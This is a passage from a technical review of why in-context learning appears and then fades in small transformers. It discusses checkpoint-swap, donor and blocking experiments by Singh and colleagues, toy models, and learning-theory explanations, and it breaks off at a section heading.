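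Singh and colleagues first replaced the second layer and output weights of every checkpoint with those from the end of the same training run. After the initial flat period, the modified checkpoints behaved almost exactly like the originals, including the rise and fall of in-context learning (ICL). The second layer of a network that no longer used ICL could therefore still perform it if it received information from the first layer of an earlier checkpoint.

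They also did the reverse, combining the input embeddings and first layer from one checkpoint with the rest of the network from later checkpoints. The network's behaviour stayed roughly as it had been at the earlier checkpoint. If ICL was dominant then, it remained dominant, however much later the second layer came from. Together, the two swaps show that changes in the first half of the network cause the switch, and that later changes in the second half contribute little to it.

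The exchanges show only that any later changes to the second layer's weights made little difference to these tests; the weights may have kept changing. Singh and colleagues also moved the input embeddings together with the first-layer heads, so the exchanges don't fully isolate the heads. The label embeddings could have changed too. The main reasons to attribute the switch to the heads are the shift in attention and the effect of disabling three heads.

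By the end of training, the first-layer heads that performed the previous-token function have lost it and taken on a new one. Both strategies use the second-layer induction heads. These comparisons of saved checkpoints do not show whether either strategy helped the other to form.

### Other small transformers

ICL also faded in deeper and shallower versions of the original network. In the 2023 experiments, depth had no consistent effect, and an 18-layer network had a lower ICL peak than the 12-layer one. ICL declined about equally steeply at different depths, so adding layers did not seem to protect it.

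To bring the task closer to language, Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with token embeddings (the vectors a model stores for its tokens) from the LLaMA family of language models. They grouped similar embeddings into 3,200 classes of five. One class contained tokens for "Britain", "England", "Madrid", "Spanish" and the French word "Espagne". They made eight such datasets, two from each of four model sizes. ICL faded in all eight, and it peaked lower and declined faster than with drawings. It was also harder to produce, and from some initial weights it never appeared. Only the embeddings came from a language model, though. The small transformers still had to match items to arbitrary labels, and their training data contained no sentences.

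Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, found the same rise and fall with a simpler architecture, a single attention head followed by a feed-forward block. Their inputs are points on a sphere, and each point belongs to the class whose centre is nearest. Each sequence contains 30 labelled points from five classes, and the network must classify one more. If every sequence has new centres, the network has to use the examples. To make memorization possible, the researchers reused a limited number of sets of centres.

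When trained on two sets, the network memorized them almost immediately and ICL barely appeared. With 4, 8 or 16 sets, ICL appeared and then faded, and with 512 or 2,048 it was more persistent. In the run with 16 sets, accuracy on new sets peaked and then fell while accuracy on the familiar sets continued to improve. Dragutinović and colleagues also identified the network's strategy from its weights. At the ICL peak, the weights resembled a known method for learning from the examples, equivalent to one step of gradient descent, but by the end of training they no longer did. This network has only one attention layer, so it can't have switched from ICL to memorization the way the two-layer network did, which shows that ICL can fade without that particular circuit.

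Their survey of earlier work lists further cases, including small transformers trained on Markov chains and on linear regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also lists simplified versions of the classification task. In all of these cases, researchers designed artificial data so that a network could either generalize from the context or memorize.

Even with such data, ICL does not always appear and then fade. The two-layer network developed ICL only when it could learn its own representation of each position in the sequence. ICL never emerged with two standard alternatives, one that uses fixed sine waves and one that rotates the vectors. Singh and colleagues suspect that previous-token heads are harder to learn with those methods. Larger networks don't have this problem, and the original 12-layer network developed ICL using sine waves.

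ICL can also fade and then strengthen again, as it did when Singh and colleagues added feed-forward blocks to the two-layer network and trained it on only five drawings per character. They restricted their main analysis to networks without these blocks, partly because such reversals make it hard to identify the final strategy. ICL persisted when the query was an exact copy of a drawing in the context instead of another drawing of the same character. With exact copies, it also persisted in the 12-layer network for as long as they trained it.

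### Language models trained on natural text

Singh and colleagues did not test language models in 2023, and they called this perhaps the most significant limitation of their work. Since then, no one seems to have published evidence that ordinary ICL fades permanently in a language model trained on natural text. Researchers have instead found a narrower ability that fades and competing strategies whose dominance shifts back and forth.

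Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, distinguish ordinary ICL, which they call conditional, from structural ICL, which still works on a token the model knows nothing about. To test for structural ICL, they replace a token's embedding with random numbers. Similarly, a person reading "the gluck is wug" can tell from its position that the invented word "gluck" is a noun.

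They first studied three MultiBERTs, versions of BERT trained from different random seeds. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal representations as input, to distinguish nouns from adjectives in real sentences. They then tested the probe on sentences like "The dog is happy", with random embeddings in place of "dog" and "happy". Accuracy on these altered sentences rose sharply early in training but fell to chance by the end.

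Anand and colleagues also tested sentences such as "The happy is dog", where a word's position conflicts with its usual part of speech. This test resembles the Flip evaluator. As training continued, the probe relied less on the word's position and more on its identity.

These results are hard to interpret because Anand and colleagues trained a new probe at each checkpoint, using familiar words. Once a word's representation encodes its usual part of speech, a probe can succeed without using position, even if the model still represents position just as well. The results show that later probes relied less on position, but not that the model could no longer use it.

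Anand and colleagues avoid this problem in their test of Pythia 1.4B by looking at the model's own predictions. They gave it arguments of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with letters chosen at random, and compared the probabilities it assigned to C, the correct answer, and B. With ordinary letters, accuracy rose to nearly 100% over training. When they replaced A with a random embedding, accuracy peaked early and then fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

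The letters have no fixed relation to one another, so the model has to find the answer in the prompt. Ordinary ICL therefore grew stronger in this test, and only its extension to an unknown token faded. One reason may be that the random embedding became less like the trained embeddings as training went on. In a small transformer trained on a related artificial task, Anand and colleagues found that the trained embeddings had formed clusters far from the random ones. Late in training, the network might still have its in-context mechanism but be unable to apply it to such inputs. The fall below 50% also suggests more than a loss of information, since a model that had only lost the information would choose C about half the time.

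Anand and colleagues saw a similar split in a version of the earlier character-label task that used tokens with learned embeddings instead of drawings. Structural ICL disappeared abruptly, while ordinary ICL persisted. Tokens in their data sometimes had labels other than their usual ones, so memorized labels were sometimes wrong. This may explain why ordinary ICL survived there but faded in the 2023 experiments.

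Other evidence from Pythia is mixed. Yin and Steinhardt found that accuracy on tasks demonstrated by examples kept rising, but Xu found that accuracy at completing repeated patterns of random tokens fell. Random sequences are unlike ordinary text, so Xu's result may be closer to the loss of structural ICL than to a general decline in ICL.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) provides the closest counterpart in large models to the Flip evaluator. It followed checkpoints of OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). One test flipped the labels of the in-context examples in eight standard sentiment or topic classification datasets. A model that follows the examples should give the flipped label, while one that relies on what it has memorized should give the usual one.

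As training continued, ICL in these models lost its dominance at some checkpoints and regained it at later ones, whereas in the two-layer transformer it declined steadily until memorized labels took over. Comparing only two checkpoints could make this fluctuation look like a permanent decline. For example, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 generalized consistently better after 4.5 trillion tokens of training than after 4.9 trillion.

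## Testing which strategy supports the other

In the two-layer transformers that develop ICL and then lose it, ICL and CIWL both use the second layer, and the first layer determines which strategy dominates. Since ICL dominates first, it could support CIWL by developing a second layer that CIWL later uses. But CIWL is already developing while ICL is strong, so CIWL could instead help ICL form. Singh and colleagues tested both possibilities by intervening during training.

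### Data that only ICL can solve

They first asked whether ICL forms more easily without a competing strategy. They trained the same kind of network with the labels reassigned at random in every sequence, so that only ICL could work.

On these data, the loss stayed on a plateau and the network learned very slowly. ICL had appeared quickly on the standard data, where every character keeps its label, so it formed more easily when it was not the only strategy available. If the two strategies only competed, ICL should have formed sooner on these data.

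This comparison changes the data as well as the available strategies, so fixed labels might help for some reason unrelated to CIWL. The earlier study of induction heads suggests what makes the task hard. In it, Singh and colleagues divided the induction circuit into three parts that have to develop together: the first layer's previous-token step, and the second layer's matching and copying. When they supplied two parts ready-made and let the network learn the third, adding characters slowed the learning of matching, and adding labels slowed the learning of copying.

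That study used only 50 characters and five labels, and the network learned ICL without any fixed associations to memorize. With 12,800 characters, and apparently as many labels, both second-layer parts should be much harder to learn. Fixed labels may matter because they give the network a second way to learn those parts.

### A second layer from a finished network

If an undeveloped second layer slows the learning of ICL, supplying a developed one should speed it up. Singh and colleagues took the second layer and output weights from the end of a standard run, when the network relied on CIWL. They froze these weights and trained the embeddings and first layer on the data that only ICL can solve. This time the network learned ICL quickly.

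So weights used for CIWL could also support ICL, and the second half of the network had been the bottleneck. It is less clear that CIWL itself helped, because supplying almost any working part of an induction circuit speeds up the rest. In the 50-character study, for example, supplying the copying part shortened the steep fall in loss from about 200,000 iterations to about 50,000.

The donor network had also used ICL earlier in its training, so the second layer might have developed through ICL, with CIWL only preserving it. In that case, the experiment would show only that ICL benefits from parts that ICL produced. Singh and colleagues pointed out this problem and designed a stricter test to avoid it.

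### Donors that never used ICL

For the stricter test, they trained a network only on sequences that ICL cannot solve, like those in the CIWL evaluator. They then copied the second layer and output weights from various checkpoints of this run into a new network, kept those weights fixed, and trained the rest of the network on the ICL-only data.

The new network could learn ICL only with weights from donor checkpoints that had seen between about 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences. The second layer had presumably not developed far enough in earlier checkpoints, and Singh and colleagues think it had become too specialized for CIWL in later ones.

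This is the best evidence that CIWL can supply something ICL needs, because these weights formed without ICL. The exact limits of the window are less certain. Singh and colleagues located them by binary search, repeatedly testing a checkpoint between a known success and a known failure. This method assumes that success begins once and ends once, so it could miss a gap in the middle. The limits also come from one donor run, and a checkpoint that seemed useless might have supported ICL in a longer experiment.

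The donor's initial weights may matter too, as they did when Singh and colleagues borrowed a first layer in the 50-character study.

Late in the CIWL-only run, the second layer could no longer support ICL, but the second layer from the end of the standard run still could, long after ICL had faded. ICL may have had a lasting effect on the layer. Alternatively, the standard data may have preserved the layer's ability to support ICL, because a drawing that matches the query always comes just before the right label. Training a donor on the standard data with ICL blocked could distinguish between these explanations.

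The timing also makes it unlikely that CIWL forms the second layer before ICL starts to use it. In the standard run, ICL was close to its peak by about 3 million sequences. Training on CIWL alone took more than three times as long to produce a second layer that ICL could use. Learning speeds on different data are only roughly comparable, but the gap suggests that both strategies shape the second layer at the same time in the standard run. This is consistent with Singh and colleagues' description, which attributes the emergence of ICL to the "simultaneous slow development" of CIWL.

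### Giving CIWL a head start

The donor experiments show CIWL helping ICL. To test whether CIWL could also prevent ICL, Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on the standard data with all the weights free to change, so that both strategies were possible.

Networks that started from early checkpoints developed ICL for a time and then lost it, as in ordinary training, while those that started from later checkpoints kept using CIWL and never developed ICL. Once CIWL is complete, it therefore competes with ICL by preventing it from forming.

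How it does so is uncertain. A network that already predicts the right label has a low loss, so there is little pressure on it to learn another method. Its second layer may also have become too specialized, as the failure of the late donors suggests. Training the late checkpoints further on ICL-only data, where CIWL fails and the pressure returns, could distinguish these explanations. If ICL then formed readily, the lack of pressure would be the better explanation.

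Chen and colleagues saw something similar in BERT, where syntactic attention no longer clearly formed if they suppressed it until an alternative strategy had developed. In both cases, the order in which strategies develop affects which ones can form. This may also be why ICL never emerges on some datasets. It did not emerge when Singh and colleagues trained the two-layer network on 1,600 characters with five drawings each, and they suggest that CIWL forms too quickly on this dataset.

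### Blocking ICL

These experiments do not rule out that ICL also helps networks learn CIWL. The one-layer transformer and the CIWL-only run show that networks can learn CIWL without ICL. But the one-layer transformer could not have formed an induction circuit, and the CIWL-only data did not reward forming one. A two-layer network trained on the standard data might still need to learn ICL before it can learn CIWL.

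To test this, Singh and colleagues disabled the induction circuit by preventing the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout a training run on the standard data.

ICL never emerged, and CIWL developed almost as it does in ordinary training. If ICL were a scaffold for CIWL, CIWL should have been late, weak or absent. ICL is therefore a by-product in relation to CIWL, even though it comes first and dominates the network's behaviour for millions of sequences.

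A result like this is convincing only if the suppression worked, and here it eliminated ICL completely. The experiment also does not need a control for general damage to training, because the block harmed CIWL very little.

CIWL also did not form much sooner when ICL was blocked, which suggests that ICL hardly delays it. The competition therefore appears to be one-sided, with established CIWL excluding ICL. Because the comparison is between the curves of one blocked run and one ordinary run, it could miss a small effect in either direction.

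In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) reduced the pressure on language models to learn copying by leaving out the loss on tokens that an induction circuit could predict. The models copied much less, but they could still learn to perform tasks from examples when the answer was not in the prompt. This is close to the experiment that Yin and Steinhardt left to future work, and it also counts against the idea that models need strong induction to develop such abilities. However, the models still did some copying, and a small amount of induction might be enough.

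### Removing the heads that carry ICL

Singh and colleagues also considered whether ICL appears only because the random initial weights happen to contain most of an ICL circuit, which training would quickly complete and later abandon. In the main run, first-layer heads 1, 4 and 7 provided the previous-token attention, so any such partial circuit should have involved these heads. To test this, they retrained the network from the same initial weights with all three heads switched off from the first step.

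ICL still emerged, only slightly later, and faded somewhat more slowly. Other heads must have taken over the previous-token function. ICL also appeared in the runs with different initial weights, so it does not seem to depend on one lucky set of heads.

Initial weights can still determine which circuit a network uses. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified transformer that could solve a task with any of several in-context circuits, and found sharp boundaries between the initial weights that led to each one. This is compatible with the head-removal result, because initialization may determine which components perform ICL without determining whether ICL appears.

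The experiment also shows that removing particular heads during training can fail to suppress a structure. Disabling heads 1, 4 and 7 in saved checkpoints had reduced ICL to chance, but when they were removed during training, the network used other heads. If Singh and colleagues had relied on this method to test whether CIWL needs ICL, they would have left ICL almost intact. Blocking previous-token attention worked because it removed the function rather than particular heads.

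### Support and displacement

Singh and colleagues call the relationship between the two strategies "coopetition", a term from game theory for competitors who also cooperate. They name three conditions for a strategy such as ICL to appear and then fade. The temporary strategy must lower the loss, it must lie close to the path the network takes towards the lasting strategy, and the lasting strategy must develop slowly enough to leave time for the temporary one.

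The second layer is a subcircuit shared by ICL and CIWL rather than a scaffold for ICL, because ICL depends on it every time it runs. The way the first layer uses it is temporary. When the first-layer heads switch roles, CIWL displaces ICL, which it had helped to emerge.

Singh and colleagues describe this as a later strategy affecting the development of an earlier one. CIWL is later only in that it becomes dominant later. It is already developing when ICL appears, so the influence still runs forward in time.

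The evidence that CIWL *can* support ICL is stronger than the evidence that it does so in ordinary training. A direct test of the second claim would suppress CIWL on the standard data and check whether ICL forms late. This is difficult because even a one-layer network can learn CIWL, so stopping first-layer heads from attending to their own labels might not prevent it. It would be more practical to mix the two kinds of data, starting with random labels in every sequence and gradually increasing the proportion of sequences with fixed labels. If CIWL supports ICL, ICL should form sooner as that proportion rises.

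### An induction head that forms unaided

ICL does not always need this kind of support. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025), an induction head forms on a task with nothing to memorize. Each sequence consists of N item-label pairs followed by a repeat of one of the items, and the network must output that item's label. The items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence.

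The transformer has two layers with one attention head each, and it keeps the output of each layer separate instead of adding it to what came before. Muşat and colleagues proved that, with all weights starting at zero and under idealized assumptions about the data and training, only 19 independent numbers can change, however large the model is. Three of these make up the induction head:

- α sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it.
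- β sets how strongly the query attends to a label that has retrieved a matching item.
- γ sets how strongly the network outputs the label it has found.

When the researchers allowed only these three numbers to change, the induction head formed in much the same way and slightly sooner, so the other 16 had not been helping.

The three numbers emerge in a fixed order, first γ, then β, then α. Before the network has learned where to attend, it reads an average of everything in the context. That average includes a little of the right label, so learning to output the average lowers the loss, and γ grows. Each label's position also contains a faint trace of the item before it, which is enough for β to start growing. Once γ and β are in place, training strongly pushes the first layer to attend to the right item, and α rises quickly. The time required grows in proportion to N for γ and N² for β and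 α, so when the number of pairs N is large, doubling it makes the induction head take about four times as long to form.

This order agrees well with the donor experiments. β and γ correspond to the second half of the network, and in both studies the first layer learns quickly once that half works. The studies differ in how easily ICL alone can build the second half. The table compares three tasks that give the network no fixed associations to memorize.

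| | Random vectors | 50 characters | 12,800 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | New in every sequence | One drawing of each character | 20 drawings of each character |
| Query | Exact copy of an item | Exact copy of an item | A drawing of the same character, usually a different one |
| Labels | New in every sequence | Five, reused | A large set, reused |
| ICL without CIWL | Forms | Forms | Forms very slowly, if at all |

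With random vectors, a single number controls copying for every possible label, so the network learns to copy all of them at once. Matching is also easy because the query is identical to one of the items. With 12,800 characters, the network has to recognize different drawings as the same character and learn to copy labels from a very large set, using representations with only 64 dimensions. The second layer should therefore benefit much more from an additional source of learning with the characters than with random vectors.

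In the result from Muşat and colleagues, "unaided" means only that the induction head did not need the other 16 numbers. No in-weights strategy was possible on their task, so they could not have observed one helping or competing with the induction head. Their findings don't contradict those of Singh and colleagues, but they do show that induction heads don't always need support from CIWL. The 50-character study shows the same in a more conventional transformer.

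### Other architectures

Singh and colleagues ran the donor and blocking experiments in two-layer networks without feed-forward blocks, and some details of that design affect the outcome. On the standard data, ICL emerged only with learned position embeddings, not with alternatives such as rotary embeddings. Yet the network in the 50-character study used rotary embeddings and learned ICL almost perfectly, so rotary embeddings don't make induction impossible. They may slow induction enough for CIWL to finish first on the larger task, which would fit the head-start experiment.

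Feed-forward blocks raise a harder problem. In one network that had them, ICL faded and then returned, so CIWL may not permanently exclude ICL in such networks. Feed-forward blocks also give a network another place to store associations, so the two strategies may depend less on the same attention heads.

Depth could matter for a similar reason. A 12-layer transformer could form ICL and CIWL in different layers, so neither would need components from the other. ICL fades in those networks too, and in Dragutinović and colleagues' network with a single attention layer, but not necessarily for the same reason. Repeating the donor and blocking experiments in deeper networks would show whether CIWL commonly supports ICL or does so only in small transformers in which both strategies have to use the same few heads.

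## Why an early structure fades

In the two-layer transformer, ICL faded even though it had contributed almost nothing to CIWL, which developed much as usual when Singh and colleagues blocked ICL. Fading alone is therefore no evidence that a structure was a scaffold, because competitors and by-products can also rise early and then decline as something else takes over.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for this curve, mostly for ICL in small transformers. Most of them can reproduce the rise and fall, so a better way to compare them is by what each predicts would happen to the later mechanism if the early one never formed.

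### A toy model with two mechanisms

Singh and colleagues condensed their explanation into a model with four vectors, a, b, c and d, which gradient descent moves towards the targets a\*, b\*, c\* and d\*. Mechanism 1 stands for ICL and consists of a, b and c. Mechanism 2 stands for CIWL and consists of d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c correspond to the transformer's second layer, and a and d to the two competing uses of its first layer. Each mechanism has its own loss:

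L₁ = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖²

L₂ = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖²

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a mechanism works only when all its parts work together. The total loss is

L = (L₁ + μ) × L₂ + α‖a⊗d‖²

Because the first term is a product, improving either mechanism lowers the loss. The offset μ favours mechanism 2, since perfecting mechanism 1 still leaves a loss of μL₂. The last term represents competition for the first layer and vanishes only if a or d is zero. When μ and α are positive, the total loss reaches zero only if mechanism 2 is perfect and a is zero.

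To see how the model gets there, suppose that b and c are already at their targets, and replace a and d with single numbers whose targets are 1. The loss becomes

L = [(1 − a)² + μ](1 − d)² + αa²d²

Gradient descent then changes the two numbers in proportion to

push on a = (1 − a)(1 − d)² − αad²

push on d = (1 − d)[(1 − a)² + μ] − αa²d

In the published simulation, a, b and c have 20 entries each, d has 160, and μ and α are both 0.1. Singh and colleagues scale each term of the loss by its size, so a vector with eight times as many entries moves about eight times as slowly for the same error. This makes mechanism 2 the slower one. The push on d is about 1.1 while a and d are both near zero, but only 0.1 once a has reached 1, because mechanism 1 has already removed most of the loss.

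That weak push is still enough. Since a moves much faster than d, a stays close to the value where the push on it is zero. The table shows that value and the push on d as d grows.

| d | a settles near | Push on d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.013 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.038 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.088 |

The push on d doesn't reach zero before d reaches 1, so d keeps rising to 1 and a falls to 0. In this simplified version, b and c are already in place for both mechanisms and neither mechanism helps the other, yet mechanism 1 still rises and fades. A difference in speed, competition, and a large enough final advantage for the slower mechanism can produce transience on their own.

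When the offset μ is zero, the push on d disappears once a reaches 1. If d is slightly above zero, the competition term pushes it back, so the faster mechanism lasts. A positive offset may be too small to change this. In the simplified version with α at 0.1, the faster mechanism fades only if the offset is above about 0.076. With an offset of 0.05, d stops at about 0.35 while a stays at 0.97. Singh and colleagues report simulations only for offsets of 0 and 0.1, and the threshold could differ when b and c can also change.

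In the full simulation, mechanism 1 was nearly complete after about 5,000 iterations and then faded. Most runs from 12 random starting points followed the same pattern, but some never left the initial plateau. When the offset was zero, mechanism 1 persisted. This result led Singh and colleagues to try the exact-copy queries that made ICL persist in the real transformer. ICL normally has to match the query to a drawing that varies, whereas CIWL matches it to a fixed label. Exact copies should remove that disadvantage for ICL.

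In the simulation, mechanism 2's loss also rose briefly as mechanism 1 neared completion. Singh and colleagues then found a similar brief rise in the transformer's loss on the CIWL evaluator. They suspect that competition temporarily sets back the slower mechanism, but say they do not fully understand the effect.

### Suppression in the toy model

Holding a at zero would suppress mechanism 1, which would affect mechanism 2 in two opposite ways. Once b and c are in place, the push on d would start at 1.1 instead of 0.1, so mechanism 2 should form sooner. But b and c would take longer to form without the push they get through mechanism 1. That push is initially nearly three times as strong as the one through mechanism 2, because a random vector with n entries typically has a correlation of about 1/√n with its target, which is 0.22 for a and 0.08 for d.

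Singh and colleagues do not report a simulation with either mechanism removed. The toy model can match the result of blocking ICL in the transformer only if the two effects roughly cancel.

The same estimate casts doubt on the toy model as an explanation of why ICL emerges, though the model explains much better why a fast mechanism fades. In the donor experiments, a second layer developed for CIWL enabled the network to learn ICL. But in the toy model, the faster mechanism drives most of the early learning of the shared vectors, so removing mechanism 2, the slower one, should delay the faster one only a little.

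### Competition without help

Some explanations of why an early structure fades do not involve it helping the later mechanism. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, summarize one such explanation from Nguyen and Reddy's (2024) *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization during In-Context Learning*. In that simplified model, a network acquires in-context learning faster than in-weights learning, and regularizing the induction mechanism can later make in-context learning fade.

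*Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation, based on accuracy. For a rare class, copying from the context is at first more accurate than relying on the few examples the model has memorized. After the model sees more examples of the class, memory becomes more accurate, because the paper's induction mechanism has limits that further training does not remove. The switch from copying to memory should therefore come earlier for common classes than for rare ones.

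In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on a finite mixture of Markov chains, processes in which the next symbol depends on the current one. They identified four strategies. A network can retrieve a chain it has memorized or infer one from the context, and in either case it can use the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs. Which strategy dominates depends on how they compete during training. If a memorizing strategy ends with a lower loss, that is enough to explain why it eventually dominates.

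The evidence for competition alone is stronger than the donor experiments might suggest. Competition is enough to produce transience in the simplified toy model. ICL also fades in Dragutinović and colleagues' network, which has a single attention head and therefore no second attention layer for two strategies to share. The induction head that Muşat and colleagues studied formed with no in-weights strategy available to help it.

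If the two mechanisms only compete, suppressing the early one should make the later one form sooner, or at least no later. The result of blocking ICL is compatible with this if competition was weak while CIWL was forming. Suppressing the later mechanism should let the early one form on time and then last. This second prediction fits poorly with how slowly ICL formed when Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels at random, and with the improvement when they supplied a second layer from CIWL. Competition may therefore fully explain why ICL fades without fully explaining why it forms.

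### Loss and complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain transience in terms of simplicity, and a faster mechanism is not necessarily the simpler one. They used a regression setup from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*. Each sequence contains pairs of an input x, made up of eight numbers, and an output y. Each y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, plus noise. The eight weights stay the same within a sequence and make up its "task". Training draws every task from a fixed list of M tasks.

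Two idealized predictors solve this problem. Ridge regression estimates the weights from the examples alone, with a mild pull towards zero, and works for any task. The memorizing predictor averages the M tasks on the list, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

weight of task t ∝ exp(−(sum of squared errors of t) / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. On the training tasks, the memorizing predictor is the best possible, while ridge regression is slightly worse. On new tasks it is the other way round.

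Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on different numbers of tasks for 150,000 steps. Models trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorizing predictor, and those trained on at least 362 ended close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose. It was lowest at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks and about step 14,700 with 128. Training used no weight decay, so this kind of transience can occur without an explicit penalty on the weights.

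The explanation comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks. In Bayesian inference, each possible setting of the weights has a probability that changes as data accumulate. For the region around a solution, the negative logarithm of this probability, apart from a constant shared by all regions, is approximately

F = nℓ + λ log n

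Here n is the number of samples, ℓ is the solution's average loss, and λ is its local learning coefficient, a kind of effective parameter count. A solution has a low λ if many small changes to the weights leave its loss almost the same. Bayesian inference favours the solution with the lower F.

As an invented example, suppose a simple solution has an average loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but the complex one has a λ 50 higher. The simple solution's total loss is then higher by 0.01n, and the complex solution's complexity penalty is higher by 50 log n, using natural logarithms.

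| Samples n | Extra cost of the simple solution | Extra cost of the complex solution | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 345 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | Simple |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | Complex |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 691 | Complex |

The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with the logarithm of n, so the difference in accuracy eventually outweighs the difference in complexity. A longer list of tasks should make ridge regression a better approximation, which narrows the gap in loss, and should also make memorizing more complex. With a loss gap of 0.001 and a complexity gap of 100, the crossover moves to about 1.42 million samples, 26 times as many as before.

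To test this, Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for the trained transformers by measuring how much the loss rose, on average, at nearby weights. Among the networks that memorized, the estimate increased with M and passed the value for ridge regression around the point where transience began. It unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks, possibly because those networks only partly implemented the memorizing predictor.

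This explanation has two larger gaps. Networks learn by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference, and no one has shown that training steps play the role of n. The formula also implies that memorization eventually replaces ridge regression for any finite list of tasks, yet the networks trained on 362 or more tasks never moved away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider three possible reasons (limited capacity, too little training, and a late collapse of many weights that may make further learning difficult) but reach no firm conclusion.

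The formula does not require the network to learn the simple solution before the complex one. If ridge regression were unavailable, the memorizing solution would only have to beat worse alternatives, so it should take over sooner. That would make the early solution a competitor rather than a scaffold. Carroll and colleagues do suggest that the presence of ridge regression influences which internal structures develop, so it could still act as a scaffold, but they did not suppress ridge regression to test this.

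### Rational choice between predictors

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* turns a similar trade-off into numerical predictions. It uses rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best possible adaptation to the data under certain constraints. The tasks are linear regression, a classification task, and estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. For each task, the network's output is treated as a weighted average of a memorizing and a generalizing predictor. With N training steps and D tasks, the log-odds of the memorizing predictor are

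log-odds = gN^(1−r) ΔL(D) − C(D)

ΔL is the generalizing predictor's extra loss on the training tasks, and C is the memorizing predictor's extra complexity. The constants g and r describe how quickly evidence accumulates. Evidence grows more slowly than N because loss improves with diminishing returns. Complexity is estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs, and a third constant sets how much it counts.

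The three constants came from fitting the formula to some of the checkpoints in 11 training runs, and the formula then also predicted the networks' behaviour at other checkpoints. Over many variants of the linear regression task, it explained 97% of the variance in their predictions on average. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the time at which memorization overtakes generalization:

N\* = (C / gΔL)^(1/(1−r))

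For example, if r were 0.5, the exponent would be 2, and doubling C/ΔL would quadruple the time to transience. In the urn task, this time did grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Networks with wider feed-forward blocks also memorized more readily, which corresponds to a weaker complexity penalty in the formula.

A close fit to behaviour doesn't show whether the network contains two mechanisms or one that changes gradually. The formula is also of little use for understanding suppression. Taken literally, it implies that removing the generalizing predictor would give the memorizing one all the weight from the first step, but a network needs time to memorize. The formula describes the balance between two predictors that are both available, and it applies only after an initial period of training. It doesn't cover how the memorizing predictor becomes available or whether generalization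 helps it do so.

### Acquisition cost and the reverse order

If early strategies come first simply because they are easier to learn, then in-weights learning should come first wherever it is easier. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) found such a case in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*. They trained four-layer transformers on two tasks and varied how long the correct answers stayed the same during training and how accurate the examples in the prompt were. To see which strategy a network used, they gave it prompts that conflicted with what it had learned in training.

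One task used handwritten characters, each labeled 0 or 1. When the labels never changed, the network at first relied on the prompt and gradually shifted to labels stored in its weights, as in earlier studies. The other task was to predict a point on a sine wave from ten example points. When the wave changed at a moderate rate, IWL faded instead. The network first relied on a wave stored in its weights and only later came to use the examples, especially when they contained little noise.

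The rule for changing the wave helps explain the order. At each step, the new height and phase were 80% of the old values plus 20% of fresh random ones. This mixing narrows their spread to about a third of what completely fresh values would have, so a single average wave is a fairly good guess, and it is easy to store. Fitting a wave to the examples is harder to learn but more accurate once learned.

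For each strategy, Ku and colleagues trained networks in conditions that strongly favoured it and added up the loss over all 50,000 steps. The total was lower for ICL on the characters and for IWL on the waves, which matches the order in which the strategies appeared. Because the total reflects how quickly networks learn, it partly restates what it is meant to explain. But it comes from separate runs, so the match was not guaranteed.

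They also directly varied how hard the labels were to learn by changing the number of characters. With 1,623 characters, the network relied more on ICL from early in training. With only 100, it started with IWL and switched to ICL later. This is good evidence that the order is not fixed, but it doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. Each label still changed about once every 2,000 steps, and between changes a character was the query about 160 times with the full set and about 2,560 times with the small one. Using fewer characters therefore made the stored labels more accurate as well as easier to learn.

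When the prompt was always correct, the network still relied more on ICL than on IWL at the end of training, even if the labels never changed. Ku and colleagues infer that IWL was too hard to learn when ICL already worked. The runs may also have been too short to show ICL fading. They covered 6.4 million sequences, whereas the shift from ICL to CIWL in Singh and colleagues' network lasted until about 20 million.

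On this account, how hard one strategy is to learn does not depend on the other, so suppressing the easier one should not delay the harder one. It might even speed it up by keeping the loss high. But Ku and colleagues also ask whether early ICL might speed up IWL on complex tasks, much as learning within a lifetime can guide and speed up genetic evolution (the Baldwin effect). They did not test this. In the two-layer transformer, ICL did not speed up CIWL, but that task may have been too easy for ICL to make a difference.

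### An early solution as an unfinished later one

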